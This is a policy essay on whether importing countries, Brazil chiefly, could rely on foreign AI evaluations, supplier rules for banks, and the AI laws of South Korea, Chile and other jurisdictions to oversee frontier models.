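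Peru's 2009 medicines law gave its regulator up to 12 months to assess a drug whose active ingredient was new to the country, but only up to 90 days if a country with strict controls had already registered the drug. Some smaller agencies in the region also use the decisions of Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, which the Pan American Health Organization recognises as a reference authority.

Brazil's health regulator, Anvisa, could use foreign approvals of Covid-19 vaccines without having to accept them. A law passed in March 2021 included Russia's health ministry among the foreign authorities whose approvals could speed up Anvisa's decisions. In April, several Brazilian states wanted to import the Russian vaccine Sputnik V, which Russia, Argentina and Mexico had authorised. Anvisa's directors unanimously refused. They said they lacked the data to judge the vaccine's safety and quality, and that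 some documents suggested the carrier virus could multiply in the body, which the vaccine's makers denied. In June the agency allowed limited imports under strict conditions.

### Could a regulator do this with AI?

Relying on other regulators works for phones and medicines because agencies share standards, can read each other's files, assess the same product, and remain free to reject it. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

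Standards are the weakest area. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 16 kinds of test or check in the AI rules it studied. Most of the rules name a test without setting a failing result. Only two provisions call for a test of how much a model adds to what its user could already do, which is the most direct way to check whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Even the definition of a dangerous model varies. South Korea's threshold for training computation is ten times the EU's, and a system there must also meet two further conditions.

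A foreign test also has to cover the same product. A phone tested in a laboratory is the same as the one sold in shops, but a foreign institute may test an AI model before release and without its filters, while a Brazilian bank's customers use a later version with the bank's own instructions added. Findings about what a model can do are therefore more likely to apply abroad than findings about what a product refuses to do. If a British institute finds that a model can write working attack software, a Brazilian agency should assume that the version sold in Brazil has the same ability behind its filters. But the agency still has to test the filters used in Brazil, even if the ones the institute tested stopped every request.

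Open-weight models are easier to match to the version that was tested. A hash, which is a short code calculated from the model's file, can show that a hospital's copy is identical to the one a foreign institute tested, as long as the hospital hasn't trained it further.

Brazil has little right yet to refuse a model, because no law requires models to be approved before sale. The AI bill would let regulators suspend one. If it passes, the ANPD could act on the British institute's findings, which the institute itself can only publish.

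### Who would share the results

Regulators looking for shared tests would naturally start with the network of government AI safety institutes. It took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It has ten members, none of them Latin American: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

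The members met in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first guidance on best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, describes the contents. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should define what they are testing, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and keep logs. An official in Brasília could use it to judge whether a foreign test was done well, but Brazil would also need the test results, which the guidance does not provide.

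Canada's institute argued in a companion post that evaluators should be as open as possible but should withhold some details, including test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. This is sensible because leaked test data could teach someone to do harm. But these are the tests that a country without specialists is least able to run itself.

American agencies may soon hold many of the most useful test results. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The testing is voluntary, and a developer might stop taking part if the agencies shared its results with dozens of other governments. CAISI, the American member of the network, has said it will "advocate for U.S. interests" there (NIST, 2026).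 Brazil would be asking CAISI for help during a trade dispute with Washington.

The European Commission can share confidential files under an agreement to protect them. Schwab and colleagues relay a suggestion that a country could keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's code of practice, and share it with the EU's AI Office. The Office could then use its own powers over the developer. Brazil might offer its incident reports and Portuguese-language tests in return for European assessments, although the better-funded partner in such exchanges tends to set the agenda.

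### Making the bank ask

Brazil's central bank has no authority over a developer in San Francisco, but it can decide what a Brazilian bank must know before using that developer's model. It already does something similar with other suppliers. Under a 2021 resolution of the National Monetary Council, a bank that buys an important data-processing or cloud service must first check that the supplier can protect the data, and must have access to reports by the supplier's independent auditors. The contract has to give the central bank access to documents and information about the service. If the service runs abroad and the central bank has no cooperation agreement with supervisors there, the buyer needs permission in advance.

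A bank that sends customers' records to a model through an API is buying data processing, so these rules can already apply. The central bank could add duties specific to AI, such as forbidding banks to use a model for credit decisions unless the developer promises to give notice of each new version, supply certain test results, and report serious failures within a day. A developer could refuse without breaking any Brazilian rule, but it would lose the bank's business.

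Schwab and colleagues found five sets of guidance for financial companies that work in roughly this way. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's 2026 guidance calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Governments can also use their position as customers. Japan's 2026 purchasing guideline requires agencies to check a generative AI system before using it and again after a major model update.

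This approach depends on the customer's bargaining power. If all of Brazil's large banks insist on the same clause, a developer will probably respond, but it will offer a credit cooperative that spends R$50,000 a year only the standard contract. The cooperative's supervisor could forbid it to sign, but then only the banks big enough to negotiate would get the best models.

A bank can also ask only about what it buys. It has good reason to want tests for wrong credit decisions and leaked records, but little reason to demand the developer's tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or the records of a model that is not yet on sale. The developer has no reason to let every customer inspect its laboratory, so the bank will usually get a certificate or a summary. Nobody asks the developer questions on behalf of people who use a chatbot at home.

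The old rules may also miss new kinds of failure. Schwab and colleagues point out that a duty to report fraud applies only when there is fraud. If a model gave thousands of customers bad advice without causing a data breach, a service interruption or a suspicious transaction, the bank might not have to report anything. Of the 97 provisions they found in rules for single sectors, 25 apply to developers or other providers. Only four of those involve evaluating the model itself, and none is enforceable.

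### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues, from the research programme Arcadia Impact and the think tank The Future Society, looked for such rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, Chile, Peru, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and had outside experts check the findings. They included only texts that define general-purpose AI or respond to its particular risks. That left 101 documents with 382 provisions in four areas.

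Of the provisions, 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Although Brazil's AI bill has not passed, the country has 18 binding provisions from three texts on courts, elections and crimes.

| Area of duty | What Schwab and colleagues found | Where the duty usually stops |
|---|---|---|
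| Assessing systemic risk | Provisions in 16 jurisdictions, but binding ones in only four | Fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority |
| Evaluating models and checking claims | 136 provisions, six of them in binding law | 90 mention self-assessment and 30 allow an independent evaluator |
| Banning uses or abilities, and watching for breaches | 183 provisions, including 127 bans | 56 percent of the bans do not say who would notice a breach |
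| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own | Only three give both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

One of those three is Brazilian and requires courts to report harmful events involving generative AI to the National Council of Justice within 72 hours. The council can order the courts to correct the problem. This works because the council already governs the courts, but the rule places no duty on the model's developer.

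Most of the legally binding duties fall on organisations that use AI or carry its output, such as public bodies and online platforms. Similarly, 90 bans target a use of AI, while 24 target something a system can do. Provisions are split more evenly between developers and these organisations once non-binding texts are included. For example, evaluation provisions apply to deployers 43 times and to providers 40 times. These governments have often set out what developers should do but have seldom made it mandatory.

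Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. If the UK AI Security Institute finds a dangerous ability in a model, it can tell the developer and publish a report, but it cannot order a change.

The counts can mislead because a long guideline produces more provisions than a short, strict law. The researchers also based their four areas partly on EU law, so the EU was always likely to cover them best. Companies may also treat non-binding guidance as binding. Japan has no binding provision in the study, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

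### Does South Korea bind developers too?

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but they later say that South Korea does, in Article 30 of its AI Basic Act. The law supports the abstract, since Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification" and the safety duty is in Article 32 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025).

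Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates South Korea's Article 32, which requires a company to identify, assess and reduce a system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A company could hardly assess a frontier model without testing it, but it may choose the tests. EU law goes further and requires adversarial testing.

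The duty covers systems that were trained with at least 10^26 calculations, use state-of-the-art technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. According to Park, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, though a few American ones probably had. Korea, an importing country, has therefore created a duty that for now falls almost entirely on foreign companies.

Enforcement of South Korea's AI law is still untested. The ministry can inspect a company's premises, demand documents and order it to stop a violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. But a company that ignores such an order risks only the same small fine as one that fails to appoint a local representative, and its records may be abroad. Fines are paused for at least a year, and the pause also covers most investigations, according to the International Trade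 Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

For high-impact uses, such as hiring and medical devices, the ministry relieved many companies that use AI in their work of duties and put the duties on developers and distributors, which is roughly the reverse of what a bank supervisor does. Park objects that developers now have to protect sophisticated business customers who control how the system operates. Although a hospital cannot retrain the model, the developer cannot make the hospital's doctors check the tool's suggestions.

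### Chile's bill

Chile's government sent Congress an AI bill on 7 May 2024, after preparing for some time. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2024) wrote in the preamble that more than 300 people had taken part in discussions for an international assessment of how ready Chile was for AI. The Chamber of Deputies approved the bill, but it was still with a Senate committee in the summer of 2026. The committee had last discussed it on 15 June, according to CNC's list of pending bills, *Movimientos proyectos semana del 06 al 10 de julio* (2026).

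Chile's AI bill would require developers and deployers to evaluate their systems, but Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Two Chilean experts told them they did not expect the bill to advance in its present form. One described the government's revised text as a close copy of the EU's law and said that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at the hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill either. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a paper from the Catholic University of Chile, had already criticised the bill's design.

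By these accounts, the resistance was domestic. Similar bills in Kenya and Nigeria have not passed either, so Brazil's delay is hardly unusual.

Chile has made some progress without the law. One expert said that the consumer protection agency had recommended that companies tell customers when they are dealing with AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves. This is one person's observation, and adding a label takes little effort. A consumer agency would find it harder to use a recommendation to get a foreign developer's safety tests.

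### Should importing countries leave developers alone?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to influence how Americans and Chinese build AI. A developer may accept a foreign rule that is easy to follow, but once the rule becomes a burden, the company can ask Washington for help and use its own economic weight. Europe's data protection law took hold while few politicians elsewhere were paying attention, but AI now has everyone's attention. Leicht adds that a government has limited influence over the United States, and using it to promote global safety leaves less for the country's own interests.

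He would put the effort into deployment instead. Governments could strengthen their defences against AI-assisted crime and attacks, and prepare for jobs and income moving to foreign companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

The American tariff on Brazil supports Leicht's warning about retaliation. His recommendation also makes sense for some of the worst risks. If criminals abroad use a model to attack a hospital in Recife, there is no Brazilian deployer to punish, and the ANPD probably cannot change the model. The hospital can still keep backups and repair known weaknesses.

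But deployment and development are hard to separate when one company does both. OpenAI both builds and deploys ChatGPT, for example, so a rule for deployers also applies to a frontier developer. Leicht recognises part of this problem and counts a market-entry condition as regulation of development if meeting it requires a company to change how it builds its models. By that test, requiring a company to name a contact in Brazil or send the ANPD a report already published in California does not regulate development. Either duty would also cost so little that most companies would probably comply.

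Schwab and colleagues reply that the countries in their study have mostly made the move Leicht recommends. They also describe gaps that a government can close without waiting for a treaty. It could require a regulator to act on an evaluation institute's findings, or name someone to watch for breaches of an existing ban. Dubai's financial free zone took a similar step in 2026, when it added accredited certifiers to check compliance with its 2023 restrictions on certain commercial uses of AI.

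Such repairs would mostly bind local institutions and companies, so Leicht would have little reason to object to them. They would make a country's existing rules work better, but they would not give the ANPD a closed model's weights, and an institute can only report on models it has been able to test.

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) are more hopeful about influence over developers. They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter if companies train models in data centres there, depend on workers there to rate models' answers, or release models that local engineers can develop further. They also expect these countries to have a say in international rules, as they did on climate and drug patents. The first two sources of influence are weak if a company can easily move the work. A large data centre would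 give Brazil more influence, but a government that offers tax breaks to attract one may be reluctant to use that influence against the investor.

### Do European rules spread by themselves?

Brazil would need fewer rules of its own if AI developers followed European rules everywhere. Some companies did this with data protection, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Once a company had rebuilt its databases and consent forms for Europe, it had little reason to maintain weaker protections elsewhere.

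Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement over whether AI companies will follow European rules worldwide. One view, which they take from a 2026 paper by Christoph, is that companies can easily vary their compliance by market. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers a full set of risk documents and everyone else the minimum. Keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model. Iradukunda, in a 2025 paper they also cite, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making less safe versions for other markets would be costly, so companies that sign the code will tend to follow it worldwide.

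Both arguments can be right, because they describe different duties. Meta's notices about AI training fit the first argument, since Meta sent them to Europeans but not to Brazilians until the ANPD intervened. If a developer trains a model to refuse help with weapons, however, the refusals are built into the weights and are present wherever the model is used. Filters fall in between, since a company can switch them on in one country and off in another.

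Another weakness is that these measures come from a voluntary European code, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. Leicht considers its safety chapter effective but doubts that the EU could enforce it against a determined American company. If he is right, Brazil would lose the benefit along with Europe and have no say in the decision.

The ANPD could partly check whether the safeguards used in Europe also reach Brazil by sending the same prompts through a Brazilian account and a European one. Similar refusals would suggest that Brazilians get the same safeguards, though not that European law is the reason. If the model gave the Brazilian account dangerous answers that it refused to give the European one, the agency could ask the company to apply its European safeguards in Brazil.
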